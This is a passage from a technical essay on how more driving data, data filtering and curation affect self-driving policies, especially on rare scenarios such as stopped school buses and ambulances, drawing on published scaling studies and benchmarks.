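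Larger batches don't change Mobileye's result if T counts examples rather than steps, because averaging over 1,000 examples makes each step less noisy but also uses 1,000 examples.

Lowering the learning rate during training probably matters more, because smaller steps let the random pushes average out. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved a result of this kind for a model that sees each example once, has noisy labels, and halves its learning rate at regular intervals. In their model, the variation in the data along different directions follows a power law with exponent a, which plays a similar role to b. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the avoidable error falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent (a−1)/a, and the noise adds only a smaller term. Their simulations gave exponents of 0.34 at a = 1.5 and 0.49 at a = 2, where Mobileye's formula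 would give 0.17 and 0.25. Linear regression is much simpler than a driving network, but the result shows that a heavy tail and noisy labels are not enough on their own to halve the exponent.

Pretraining means first training a network on a large general collection of images or text. A pretrained network may already recognise a school bus's stop arm, in which case it needs the driving data only to learn how to respond. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list pretraining among the methods that improve the signal-to-noise ratio, but they don't measure how much driving data it saves.

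If engineers reweight the data so that the network sees a rare clip w times as often, p in the formula becomes wp, and the number of steps needed falls by a factor of w² as long as noise is the obstacle. Showing the clip ten times as often cuts the number of steps a hundredfold. Kunstner and colleagues also found that giving rare classes more weight can help plain gradient descent, though it changes the training objective. But engineers have to find the rare clips first, and repeating three clips of a school bus in sunshine won't show the network a school bus in the rain.

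Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, can also fail to teach the model anything from hard cases. In the method that *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested on questions about driving scenes, a model answers each question eight times and learns from the differences between the rewards. If all eight answers to a difficult question are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. The same happens when all eight answers are correct. By the end of 500 training steps, the rewards no longer differed within any group of eight.

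### The Chinchilla exponents

Mobileye's essay also cites a measurement, which it attributes to the "Chinchilla law" for language models, that error falls with the number of training examples at an exponent below 0.1. The theory gives an exponent of exactly 0.1 when b is 1.25, so the measurement appears to support the theory.

The published Chinchilla exponents are much higher. Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced the language model Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the loss with the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. They estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

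Later estimates of the data exponent are higher still. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla results in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and estimated it at about 0.37, as Lin and colleagues report. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives about 0.35 for a fit that required the two exponents to be equal. The exponent for total computation is lower than the one for data, but *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) still puts it at about 0.154.

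The discrepancy may come from E, the term for unavoidable loss. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with E at 1.69, doubling the tokens would reduce the data-related part of the loss by about 18% but the total loss by only about 1.5%. A power law fitted to the total loss would therefore have a much smaller exponent. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws without such a term in 2020, and the exponents usually quoted from their work are below 0.1. Mobileye may have had these exponents in mind, but an exponent for the total loss doesn't describe how quickly avoidable errors fall.

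Correcting the essay's exponent from 0.1 to 0.28 lowers the data needed to cut the error a hundredfold from 10^20 times as much to about 14 million times as much. That is still a lot of data, so the general point about diminishing returns holds.

The Chinchilla measurements can't confirm the theory, because nobody has measured b independently. An exponent of 0.28 would fit Mobileye's formula if b were about 2.3 and the one-encounter formula if b were about 1.4. Exponents measured on driving data are better evidence about driving.

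### Memorising a single example

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) studies what a learner should do with an example unlike any other in its training data. Feldman divides the data into subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle, and assumes that their frequencies have a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Such a single example may come from a subpopulation that has a frequency of around 1/n and is likely to appear again, or from one so rare that it will hardly ever matter. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the learner has to fit all of these examples to avoid missing the useful ones.

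Fitting an example that appears only once often means memorising it. Feldman measures memorisation by how much less likely the trained model would be to give an example its recorded label if that example had been missing from the training data. If a policy stops for an unusual school bus only because its training set included one clip of such a bus, it has memorised that clip.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds of input, where the r-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/r, and a dataset of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the dataset. A learner that does not fit them will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. The best possible error rate is about 15% if there are ten equally common labels.

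Feldman's theory explains why it is worthwhile to fit examples that appear only once, but Mobileye's argument is about whether gradient descent can do it. It usually can on ordinary image datasets, where Feldman notes that networks typically fit 95–100% of their training examples. Networks can also fit over 90% of the large image dataset ImageNet after researchers replace all its labels with random ones, which leaves no pattern to learn. This suggests that noise does not generally stop networks from learning individual examples. But image networks usually go through the same data many times, and ImageNet's classes are far more balanced than driving scenarios.

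According to Feldman, limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy most on the less frequent groups. Techniques that limit it include compressing a network, which is relevant to a car with limited onboard computing power, and using training methods that protect the privacy of people in the data. In one comparison he cites, a privacy-protecting method reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%.

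Memorisation also preserves mistakes, such as a recorded driver passing a stopped school bus. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features.

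### Failures that barely affect the average

Training normally minimises the average loss, so even severe failures can count for little if they are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Suppose this situation makes up one example in a million and the policy fails every time, with a loss of 10, while the average loss on routine examples is 0.01. Eliminating the failure would reduce the average loss by 0.00001, the same as reducing the loss on routine examples by 0.1%. A network with limited capacity or training time may therefore get slightly better at routine driving and still fail to avoid the motorcyclist.

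The finished car's average time between failures may likewise look acceptable even if the car would hit every fallen motorcyclist it met. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that a car has to be safe across the range of scenarios as well as on average, and propose training against the worst scenario.

The average loss in imitation learning measures how far the model's actions are from the recorded driver's, not how much harm they would do. A harmless difference in lane position on an empty road can therefore add more to the loss than a small but fatal difference beside a motorcyclist. Giving more weight to examples where a mistake would be dangerous would correct part of this while still taking frequency into account. Frequency matters because two cars with the same rate of equally serious crashes do the same amount of harm, whether the crashes come from one predictable failure or from thousands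 of unrelated ones.

A predictable failure also has consequences that a crash rate doesn't measure. It repeatedly endangers the same people, such as children getting off a school bus, and every car with the same software will have it. But engineers can reproduce it, which makes it easier to fix than thousands of unrelated failures.

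## Scaling measurements: what more data has bought

Theory predicts how an idealised learner improves with more examples. Researchers test how real driving networks improve by training the same kind of network on increasingly large datasets and measuring its error on recordings it has not seen. They fit a curve to the results, called a scaling law, and can extend it to estimate how much data the next improvement would take.

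### From 16 hours to 8,192

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured scaling at NVIDIA with ten datasets, each twice as large as the one before. The datasets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, and the largest covered more than 400,000 kilometres in over ten countries. The mix of road types, weather and times of day was nearly the same in every dataset, with about 5% of the driving on snow or ice, so the larger datasets added more driving of the same kinds.

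In the main experiments, the network received a single image from a forward-facing camera, the car's current motion, and an instruction such as "turn". It predicted one path for the next three seconds. The researchers left out earlier images because a network can predict the next few seconds so well from a car's past motion that it may hardly use its view of the road. They mainly measured error as the distance between the predicted position after three seconds and the position the driver reached.

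This error fell by about 42% from the smallest dataset to the largest, to 0.91 metres. On the fitted curve, about four-fifths of that improvement had come by 512 hours of data. The final doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the error by only 2.6%.

The curve has the form E + A/D^0.396, where D is the number of hours and E is a floor of about 0.85 metres. With 8,192 hours, the network was within 7% of that floor, so each further gain requires much more data than the last.

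| Further reduction in error | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

On this curve, no amount of data would reduce the error by 7%. Even the figures in the table are probably optimistic. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the curve to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

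A company with a large fleet could easily record 273,000 hours of driving. At the dataset's average speed of about 50 kilometres an hour, that is 8.5 million miles, roughly a thousandth of what Tesla's customers have driven under supervision. But the company would have to process and train on 34 times as much data for a 5% improvement.

However, the floor depends partly on the network. The researchers replaced the image-processing part of the network with a larger one, which raised the total from 18.4 million parameters to 31.5 million. The larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match what the smaller one achieved with 8,192. Some of the remaining error probably comes from drivers choosing between equally good actions.

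The exponent also depends heavily on the floor. A fit to the five smallest datasets gave an exponent of 0.13 and no floor, while adding the sixth dataset gave 0.33 and a floor of 0.79 metres. The fitted exponent is therefore a poor test of the exponents that theory predicts.

### Turns and lane changes

NVIDIA's results also show how the network improved on manoeuvres that were less common in the data.

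| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours | Hours the larger network needed to match the 8,192-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.90 m | 0.88 m | 2,970 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.79 m | 1.73 m | 2,597 |
| Changing lanes | 3.0% | 1.58 m | 1.54 m | 1,815 |

According to the fitted curves, the full increase in data reduced the error by about 42% for lane keeping, 41% for turning and 30% for lane changes. Frequency alone doesn't explain these differences. Lane changes were the least common manoeuvre and improved least, but turning improved about as much as lane keeping despite being far less common.

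Lane changes depend partly on traffic beside the car, which a forward-facing camera may not show. In a test with 512 hours of data, adding left and right cameras reduced the error by 4–5% for turns and lane changes but made almost no difference to lane keeping. The larger network also reduced the amount of data needed, most of all for lane changes. For an uncommon manoeuvre, a better view or a larger network may therefore help more than additional recordings.

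None of these manoeuvres is rare in the sense that matters for safety. Even lane changes account for about 250 of the 8,192 hours.

### When the policy drives

Naumann and colleagues tested whether more data also improved driving by letting their policies control a car in NVIDIA's simulator. They used two motorway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane, and measured the average distance before the car left the drivable area. This distance rose with the amount of training data up to 256 hours and then levelled off at around one kilometre, although the open-loop error continued to fall.

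Making the training images look more like simulated ones did not remove the plateau, nor did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift, which more recordings of competent drivers would do little to correct. They suggest adding examples of recoveries to the training data, or training the policy in closed loop.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo found in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) that closed-loop results did keep improving. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Their networks received the output of Waymo's perception system rather than camera images. This output included lanes, traffic lights and the positions of other road users over the previous five seconds. From it, the networks predicted the paths of eight road users for the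 next 11 seconds.

The researchers trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of total computation. At each level, they looked for the combination of network size and number of examples that gave the lowest loss. The best network size grew as computation to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples as computation to the power 0.44. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The lowest loss fell as a power of computation, again towards a floor.

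The best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computation, and they needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because networks need many examples to capture the less common kinds of driving.

In the closed-loop test, each policy drove a set route for 30 seconds at a time, in scenarios chosen to be interesting and varied. Some other road users replayed their recorded movements, while others reacted to the car. A run counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver. The number of failures fell steadily as training computation increased.

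Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, presents this as the first sign that more data and computation can improve "real-world" performance. But the driving was simulated, and the amount of data and the size of the network grew together, so the result doesn't show what data alone contributed. The technical report includes the caveat that the range of computation was too small to establish a power law for the driving measures.

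### Why the closed-loop results may differ

| | NVIDIA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| What the network receives | One camera image and the car's current motion | Lanes, lights and road users' positions over five seconds |
| Network size | Roughly constant as data grows | Grows along with the data |
| Test scenarios | Two motorway scenarios with little traffic | A varied set selected for interest |
| Length of a run | Until the car leaves the drivable area | 30 seconds |
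| What counts as failure | Leaving the drivable area | Causing a collision, or far more or less progress than the human driver |

One likely reason is the difference in inputs. NVIDIA's network learned from real images but drove using simulated ones. Waymo's network received lists of positions, which probably differ much less between a recording and a simulation. Five seconds of history may also help a policy detect drift. Waymo's software also generated 128 possible paths every tenth of a second and chose one that lay close to the others, which may have removed some errors before they could build up.

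The definitions of failure matter too. A Waymo policy that drifted off the road would fail the test only if it hit something or its progress changed a lot, so Waymo's count might leave out the problem that NVIDIA measured. However, tests on two nearly empty motorways can't show whether a policy has become better at dealing with other road users.

Neither study isolates the cause. The two teams also disagree about what an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues found. Naumann and colleagues report that its closed-loop results levelled off early, while Baniodeh and colleagues report that its open-loop and closed-loop results followed a power law.

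### Is data still the bottleneck?

Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Cruise varied the amount of data and network size separately in *DriveGPT*. They selected 120 million short segments from millions of miles of human driving in the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The segments were mostly urban, and half were recorded at night. The networks had between 1.5 million and 1.4 billion parameters and predicted a road user's next action from a map and the recent movements of nearby road users.

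In Huang and colleagues' study, the loss fell with the amount of data at an exponent of 0.102, so doubling the data reduced it by about 7%. That exponent is much smaller than NVIDIA's 0.396, but the two are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor and the studies measured different kinds of error. NVIDIA's researchers got an exponent of 0.13 from their five smallest datasets, where they too in effect fitted a curve without a floor.

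Larger networks helped only when there was enough data. With up to 21 million segments, network size made hardly any difference. With 42 million, the loss improved up to a size of 12 million parameters, and with all 120 million it improved up to about 94 million. Beyond that, the loss stopped improving and the networks eventually overfitted, fitting their training examples at the expense of new ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that data was the main bottleneck. They estimated that a further 10% reduction in the loss would take 350 million more examples, and a 20% reduction would take 1.4 billion more.

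This doesn't contradict NVIDIA's finding that a larger network could replace thousands of hours of data. NVIDIA's smaller network had too little capacity for its largest datasets, while Cruise's largest networks had more capacity than they could use.

Some of the missing data might come from other drivers, because a self-driving car also records the traffic around it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on other road users' movements and tested them on the paths of Waymo's cars. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful for training as two to three miles driven by a Waymo safety driver. But all the observations came from Waymo's cars, so they covered only the places and times in which those cars were driving.

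Huang and colleagues also claim that large networks trained on extensive data handle edge cases better. Their examples include a lane change in heavy traffic and a cyclist in the opposite lane, both fairly ordinary situations in a city. They compared their model with one that had about a fiftieth of the parameters and training data, so the examples don't show how much of the improvement came from data and how much from size.

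### A hundred times the data on difficult scenarios

In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames of driving, then tested them on 100 challenging scenarios. They measured the average error of the predicted path over three seconds and how often that path would have caused a collision.

Li and colleagues built some of their networks on Emu3 and Qwen2.5-VL, large models pretrained on images and text. They argue that such models learn too little from driving actions alone, because an action contains far less information than an image. They therefore trained some versions to predict camera images as well. They compared these with TransFuser, a network designed for driving.

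| Network | Change in path error, 700,000 to 70 million frames | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, 50 million parameters | −28% | −16% |
| TransFuser, 7 billion parameters | −43% | −24% |
| Emu3 | −4% | −14% |
| Emu3, also predicting images | −34% | −25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −22% | −22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, also predicting images | −21% | −41% |

With a hundred times as much data, the collision rate fell by 14% to 41%. Even at the fastest of these rates, cutting collisions tenfold would take hundreds of millions of times as much data.

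Li and colleagues say that networks trained only on actions stop improving early. This is largely true of the path error of the Emu3-based network, but not of the others. Predicting images did not always help. With 700,000 frames, it raised the collision rate of the Qwen2.5-VL-based network by 11%.

A lower path error does not guarantee fewer collisions. With 70 million frames, the larger TransFuser had a slightly lower path error than the smaller version but a 14% higher collision rate.

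Li and colleagues had balanced the 70 million frames across scenarios and added a large share of challenging and safety-critical events, so a random sample of ordinary driving might have helped less. The test set was also small, and challenging scenarios are not necessarily rare.

More data from a different source could make a network worse. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks on nuPlan, a large public dataset, and then on NAVSIM, a smaller one with more difficult manoeuvres. The larger TransFuser and the Emu3 network trained only on actions did worse on NAVSIM with the nuPlan training than without it, while the versions that also predicted images did better.

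### What the networks learn about other vehicles

A falling error doesn't show why a policy drives better. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) looked inside networks trained on between 100 and about 80,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The study excluded scenes with traffic lights or overpasses because its simulator couldn't handle them. A cloned policy's closed-loop performance improved with more data but began to level off after about 20,000 scenes.

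They used linear probing, which means training a simple classifier to read information from a network's internal values. Here, the classifier had to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If it predicted better from the internal values than from the raw input, the network had probably learned something useful about that vehicle's movement.

For the cloned policy, this advantage grew up to about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off. The gains were larger for vehicles going straight than for vehicles turning or reversing. With more data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles but still did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

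The probes showed a clear signal near the policy's own car only in the last second before a collision, which Jeon and colleagues consider too late to avoid the crash. Because they looked at runs that ended in collisions, their analysis doesn't show how early the signal appeared when a policy avoided one.

Another test suggests that the policies had learned a shortcut, possibly using traffic as a clue to where the road went. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles from a scene, the policies left the road more often and made less progress, although driving should have become easier. Training on more scenes reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

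Finally, the researchers changed what a network internally predicted about another vehicle, sometimes to correct a mistake and sometimes to create an apparent conflict. They did this with both the cloned policy and one trained by reinforcement learning, and with a separate traffic prediction model. The planned path of the network's own car changed in 113 of 181 cases. Better predictions could therefore lead to better plans, though only 34 of the cases involved correcting a mistake. The researchers also read the plans from the networks' internal values without letting the cars drive them.

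### Errors in rare scenarios

None of these scaling studies plots error against how often a scenario occurs. Naumann and colleagues explicitly leave out corner cases, another term for edge cases, because finding them would require subjective definitions and special labelling. Their breakdown by manoeuvre and Jeon and colleagues' breakdown by direction of travel come closest, but both use only a few broad categories.

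Baniodeh and colleagues use one measure that gives less common manoeuvres more weight. It averages scores across groups of paths, such as driving straight, turning left and making a U-turn, so U-turns count as much as driving straight. But it gives a single figure for all the groups, and they use it to study how many possible paths a trained network should generate, not how much data it needs.

The datasets are also too small to provide much evidence about very rare events. If NVIDIA's largest dataset, which covers about 250,000 miles, were a random sample of driving, it would have a 2.5% chance of containing an event that happens once in 10 million miles. Waymo's 5.6 million miles would have a 43% chance. NVIDIA's test set, at about 5,300 miles, would have a chance of roughly one in 1,900.

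Even if a test set contained rare events, the average error would hide the policy's failures on them. If one clip in 100,000 shows a stopped school bus and the policy predicts that the car will continue at 30 miles an hour instead of remaining stationary, the prediction is wrong by 40 metres after three seconds. That error adds only 0.4 millimetres to the average. NVIDIA's last doubling of the data reduced the average by 24 millimetres, 60 times as much. The scaling curve could therefore look smooth even if the policy failed at every stopped school bus.

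The curves also do not show that performance in rare scenarios fails to improve. According to Jeon and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. This suggests that the choice of data can matter as much as its volume.

### Testing the tail directly

Waymo has released WOD-E2E, a public dataset of rare and difficult situations for end-to-end driving systems. Each test scene is a critical moment from a longer recording. A policy plans a path from that moment, and the Rater Feedback Score grades the path out of 10. The score is based on example paths that people have rated, and it depends heavily on how far the policy's path is from them.

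In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether this score and path error measure safety. They report that their own planner, VMA, achieved the best score on the official benchmark, 8.06. They compared VMA with two other planners, RAP and their reconstruction of Poutine, on 151 scenes from the dataset, after removing scenes where the future was too uncertain, the human driver kept a constant speed, or camera errors made the path hard to judge.

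For each scene, annotators compared the planner's path with the human driver's and decided whether the planner had added a threat. Sun and colleagues defined 32 kinds of threat based on California's driver handbook. AI systems then helped classify and check the threats, and people made the final decisions in unclear cases.

| Planner | Average path error over five seconds | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
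|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine had the lowest path error but the most added threats, while RAP had the highest path error and the fewest added threats. VMA and RAP differ in added threats by only about three scenes, but the gap between Poutine and the other two is much larger.

The Rater Feedback Score did not reliably identify safe paths either. Of the paths in the highest score range, 40% added a threat. In one scene, the human driver yielded to a cyclist, but a planner that didn't yield received a perfect 10. In another, the human driver stayed stopped for five seconds, while RAP's path moved slowly into a junction with crossing traffic and also received a 10. The score doesn't use the human driver's path as a reference, because several actions may be acceptable.

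Path error is still somewhat useful. For any one planner, larger errors tended to go with more threats, but the relationship was weaker when Sun and colleagues compared different planners. Errors after five seconds were a better guide than errors over three seconds, because some dangerous plans look harmless until the car enters a junction or reaches an obstacle. NVIDIA's study and *DriveVLA-W0* both measured path error over only three seconds.

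The threat rates also need some caution. A planner that adds a threat in 65% of scenes wouldn't crash in 65% of them, because the most common category of threat is poor driving quality. Annotators were supposed to flag any plausible future risk, and the three on the research team agreed with one another more than the two outsiders did. Sun and colleagues tested finished planners without varying their training data, so their results don't show whether more data would reduce the number of threats.

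Sun and colleagues argue that their method identifies difficult scenes more consistently than path error does. Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP did, while the overlap for the tenth of scenes with the largest path errors was only 56%. But this comparison is misleading, because Poutine added a threat in about half of all scenes, so chance would produce an overlap of around 53%, compared with only about 10% for the worst tenth. A large path error may therefore still be a good way to find scenes that different policies handle badly, even if a small one doesn't show that a policy is safe.

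## How selection can remove a scenario without showing it

The scaling studies measured how much networks improve when they are trained on more driving data. Developers leave out most of what a fleet encounters, and what they leave out isn't a random sample. A scenario can therefore be common on the road but scarce in the training set without this showing in any overall figure.

The number of examples that reach training is the number of occurrences multiplied by the retention rate at each step. In the hypothetical example below, a fleet encounters 10,000 stopped school buses.

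| Step | Share kept | Clips left |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | 20% | 2,000 |
| The car uploads the clip | 50% | 1,000 |
| The clip passes the quality filter | 80% | 800 |
| The driver passes the good-driving filter | 95% | 760 |
| The clip survives near-duplicate removal | 30% | 228 |
| The labelling software can handle it | 70% | 160 |

Four of the six steps keep at least half of what reaches them, but together the six keep only 1.6%. Doubling the fleet or raising the trigger's share from 20% to 40% would double the final number, but neither change helps if any step keeps nothing.

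If the developer keeps one clip in 10,000 overall, keeping 1.6% of the clips with stopped school buses makes them 160 times as common in training as on the road, which is the purpose of selection. Selection becomes a problem when it keeps clips of a scenario at a rate far below the average, or keeps none.

Engineers have to measure the share of clips that each step keeps using only the clips that survived the earlier steps. Suppose a trigger saves only the 20% of school bus stops in which the driver braked hard, and a later filter removes jerky driving. Almost no stops would survive both steps, because the filter rejects the clips that the trigger saves. But if engineers tested the filter on all school bus stops, it might keep 80%, and they would wrongly estimate that 16% (80% of 20%) survive both steps.

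### Triggers and upload limits

Kognic's *Scaling curation for fleet data* gives hard braking and heavy steering as typical triggers for saving data. A driver who sees the school bus early and stops gently does neither, so the car saves nothing. The trigger is more likely to fire for drivers who react late, so the policy learns the scenario mainly from them.

Karpathy (2025), *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, describes a more targeted trigger. This is a Tesla patent filed in 2019, so it describes a possible design, which Tesla's cars may not use. Engineers choose something they want more examples of, such as tunnel exits or shopping trolleys in the road. They train a small classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples and send it to the fleet, where it can start collecting within minutes. The car keeps a recording if the classifier's score passes a threshold and any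 other conditions hold, such as the car being in a certain place or the driver having just switched off an automated driving feature.

This method can find a scenario that selecting for hard braking would miss, but only after someone has thought of it. The classifier also uses the intermediate output of the network already running in the car. If that network has never learned to distinguish a folded stop arm from an extended one, its output may give the classifier little information for telling them apart.

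The patent also mentions a limit on collection, such as one recording every 30 minutes. Under that limit, a car that follows a school bus through six stops in 20 minutes would contribute one clip, probably of the first stop. If a child ran back across the road at the fifth stop, the collected data would not include it, even though the car was there.

Once clips are uploaded, engineers search them, and searches for combinations are the hardest. For example, Kognic says that if engineers search for a light that has just turned green while a pedestrian starts to cross too late, the top results tend to include many green lights and many pedestrians, but few clips with both. Kognic sells human review of such results, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim. Foretellix's *Automated Scenario Curation to Efficiently Evaluate Safety/Performance of an ADS* describes software that compares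 recordings with a library of defined scenarios and passes only the matching stretches to training, so a scenario missing from the library is never retained.

### Faulty clips and boring ones

Quality filters remove recordings that would teach a network something false. *AXE* (2026), the technical report of an entry in a simulated driving challenge, lists among these clips with inconsistent map or route geometry, clips with labelled objects that no camera frame supports, and clips in which the car leaves the mapped drivable area. These are sensible reasons to distrust a clip, but a recording can also differ from the map because roadworks have moved the lanes, and a driver may leave the drivable area to avoid a crash.

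Some filters remove scenes because they are difficult to process. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), which trains a driving simulator, drops clips with an average speed above 45 km/h and scenes with more than 20 labelled objects per frame, to limit motion blur and confusion about objects that hide one another. A street outside a school at the end of the day could easily have more than 20 such objects. A developer who hopes to use simulation to make up for missing crowds may therefore find that the simulator wasn't trained on crowds either.

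Other filters remove driving that looks too easy. Before fine-tuning a driving model by reinforcement learning, *NoRD* (2026) discards every example in which the car ends up within 0.2 metres of where it would be if it had kept its current velocity. A car waiting behind a school bus meets this test because it doesn't move, and the filter can't distinguish waiting for children to cross from waiting in a traffic jam. It would keep the moment when the driver brakes for the bus but discard the long wait afterwards, which is when the cars in Waymo's school bus recall set off too early.

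### Filters for good driving

Developers have good reason to filter out bad driving, since a policy trained to imitate drivers also copies their mistakes. Experiments with robot arms support the practice. *Learning from the Best* (2026) scored demonstrations by how smooth the movement was. Training on the smoothest sixth of the demonstrations for one set of simulated tasks gave a 16% higher success rate than training on all of them. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) trains a classifier to estimate how likely each moment of a demonstration is to lead to success, then discards demonstrations whose average estimate is low.

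But the right response to a rare event on the road may look like bad driving. An emergency stop is not smooth, and drivers may also need to break an ordinary rule, as in the following invented example.

Suppose a developer has 10 million clips, of which 500 show drivers crossing a red light to let an ambulance pass. A filter meant to remove traffic violations drops 2% of all clips but 90% of the ambulance clips, leaving 50. The developer sees only that the filter kept 98% of the data, which doesn't reveal this loss.

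Suppose the trained policy fails in this scenario, with a loss ten times its average elsewhere. The 50 remaining clips would raise the mean loss on the filtered set by about 0.005%, and the original 500 would raise it on the unfiltered set by about 0.045%, so neither average would reveal the failure.

The surviving 50 are also unlikely to be typical. The filter probably kept them because it didn't detect the violation. A lorry may have hidden the traffic light, or the sun may have washed it out. A policy trained on them might learn to make way for an ambulance only when it can't see a red light.

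### A public benchmark with both kinds of filter

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a public benchmark that scores a four-second driving path between 0 and 1 and uses the scores to filter scenes. The benchmark drops a scene as too easy if a car that kept its speed and heading would score above 0.8. It also drops a scene if the human driver scores below 0.8, which the paper treats as a sign of faulty labels or a scene without an acceptable solution.

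The filter makes the benchmark harder. A policy that keeps the same speed and heading scores 79% on the original data and 22% on the filtered set, while the human score rises from 91% to 95%.

A path that leaves the drivable area scores zero. The filter should therefore remove examples of a driver mounting the kerb to let an ambulance through. Examples of a driver crossing a red light for the same reason could stay in, because the 2024 score doesn't account for traffic lights.

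The filter might also remove correct behaviour around school buses. If a path avoids collisions and stays on the road, its score is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2). Progress is measured against how far a reference planner could get without colliding or leaving the road, a limit that presumably doesn't account for stop arms. A driver who waits for an oncoming school bus makes no progress, so they score at most 7/12, or 0.58, and the filter would classify this as bad driving or bad labelling. If the driver is waiting directly behind the bus, no progress is possible, so the score ignores the lack of it. But a car that stays still then also gets full marks, so the scene counts as too easy.

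Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, later rescored the human driver in all 103,288 training scenes. They found no scenes in which the driver left the drivable area, as expected after filtering, though there may have been few to begin with. They also found 34 scenes in which the driver scored below 0.8, which the documented rule should have removed. They could not find the code that produced the list of scenes, and the public software cannot reapply the rule.

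NAVSIM applied the same filters to the test scenes, so a policy that never learned to mount the kerb for an ambulance would probably not face that situation in the test.

### Near-duplicates and labelling failures

Thinning out similar clips can do little harm on average. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) cites a planner that performed as well with a carefully chosen tenth of its data as with all of it. The risk of losing a rare scenario depends on how the software measures similarity. Two images of a school bus, one with the stop arm folded and one with it out, differ in a small patch of pixels but call for opposite responses.

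Image search systems often miss such details. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) used eight systems to search for cars with an open boot. Most struggled to return even one correct image in their top five, apparently because they matched the boot but gave little weight to whether it was open. One system got all five right. If software used one of the weaker systems to remove near-duplicates, it might keep the image of the bus with its arm folded and discard the other as a copy.

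Labelling can also lose the most complicated moments. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* trains a planner on the paths of other cars. It discards any car that isn't visible at every time step, since the gap might be a sensor fault, and any that goes more than 50 metres from the recording vehicle. The first rule would discard a car that pulls over for an ambulance and briefly disappears behind it.

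### Outside the support

If 50 ambulance clips pass the filter, engineers can give them more weight in training. Counting each clip about ten times would restore the scenario's original share of the data, and counting it about 2,000 times would bring that share to 1%. The policy would still learn from only 50 encounters, including any peculiarities that helped them pass the filter.

If no clips survive, the scenario is outside the support and reweighting can't bring it back. The training loss can be written as a sum over scenarios:

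L = Σ q(s) · ℓ(s)

Here q(s) is the share of the training set that shows scenario s, and ℓ(s) is the policy's average loss on that scenario. When q(s) is zero, ℓ(s) drops out of the sum. For example, two policies might drive identically except that one makes way for ambulances at red lights and the other blocks them. If the training set never shows this scenario, their training losses are equal, so training doesn't favor either. Which one the developer gets depends on things such as the network's design, pretraining and random starting values.

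A test set drawn from the same filtered clips is missing the same scenario. Even if 50 clips of the scenario remain among 9.8 million, a random test set of 100,000 clips has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

### When the scenario survives but the response does not

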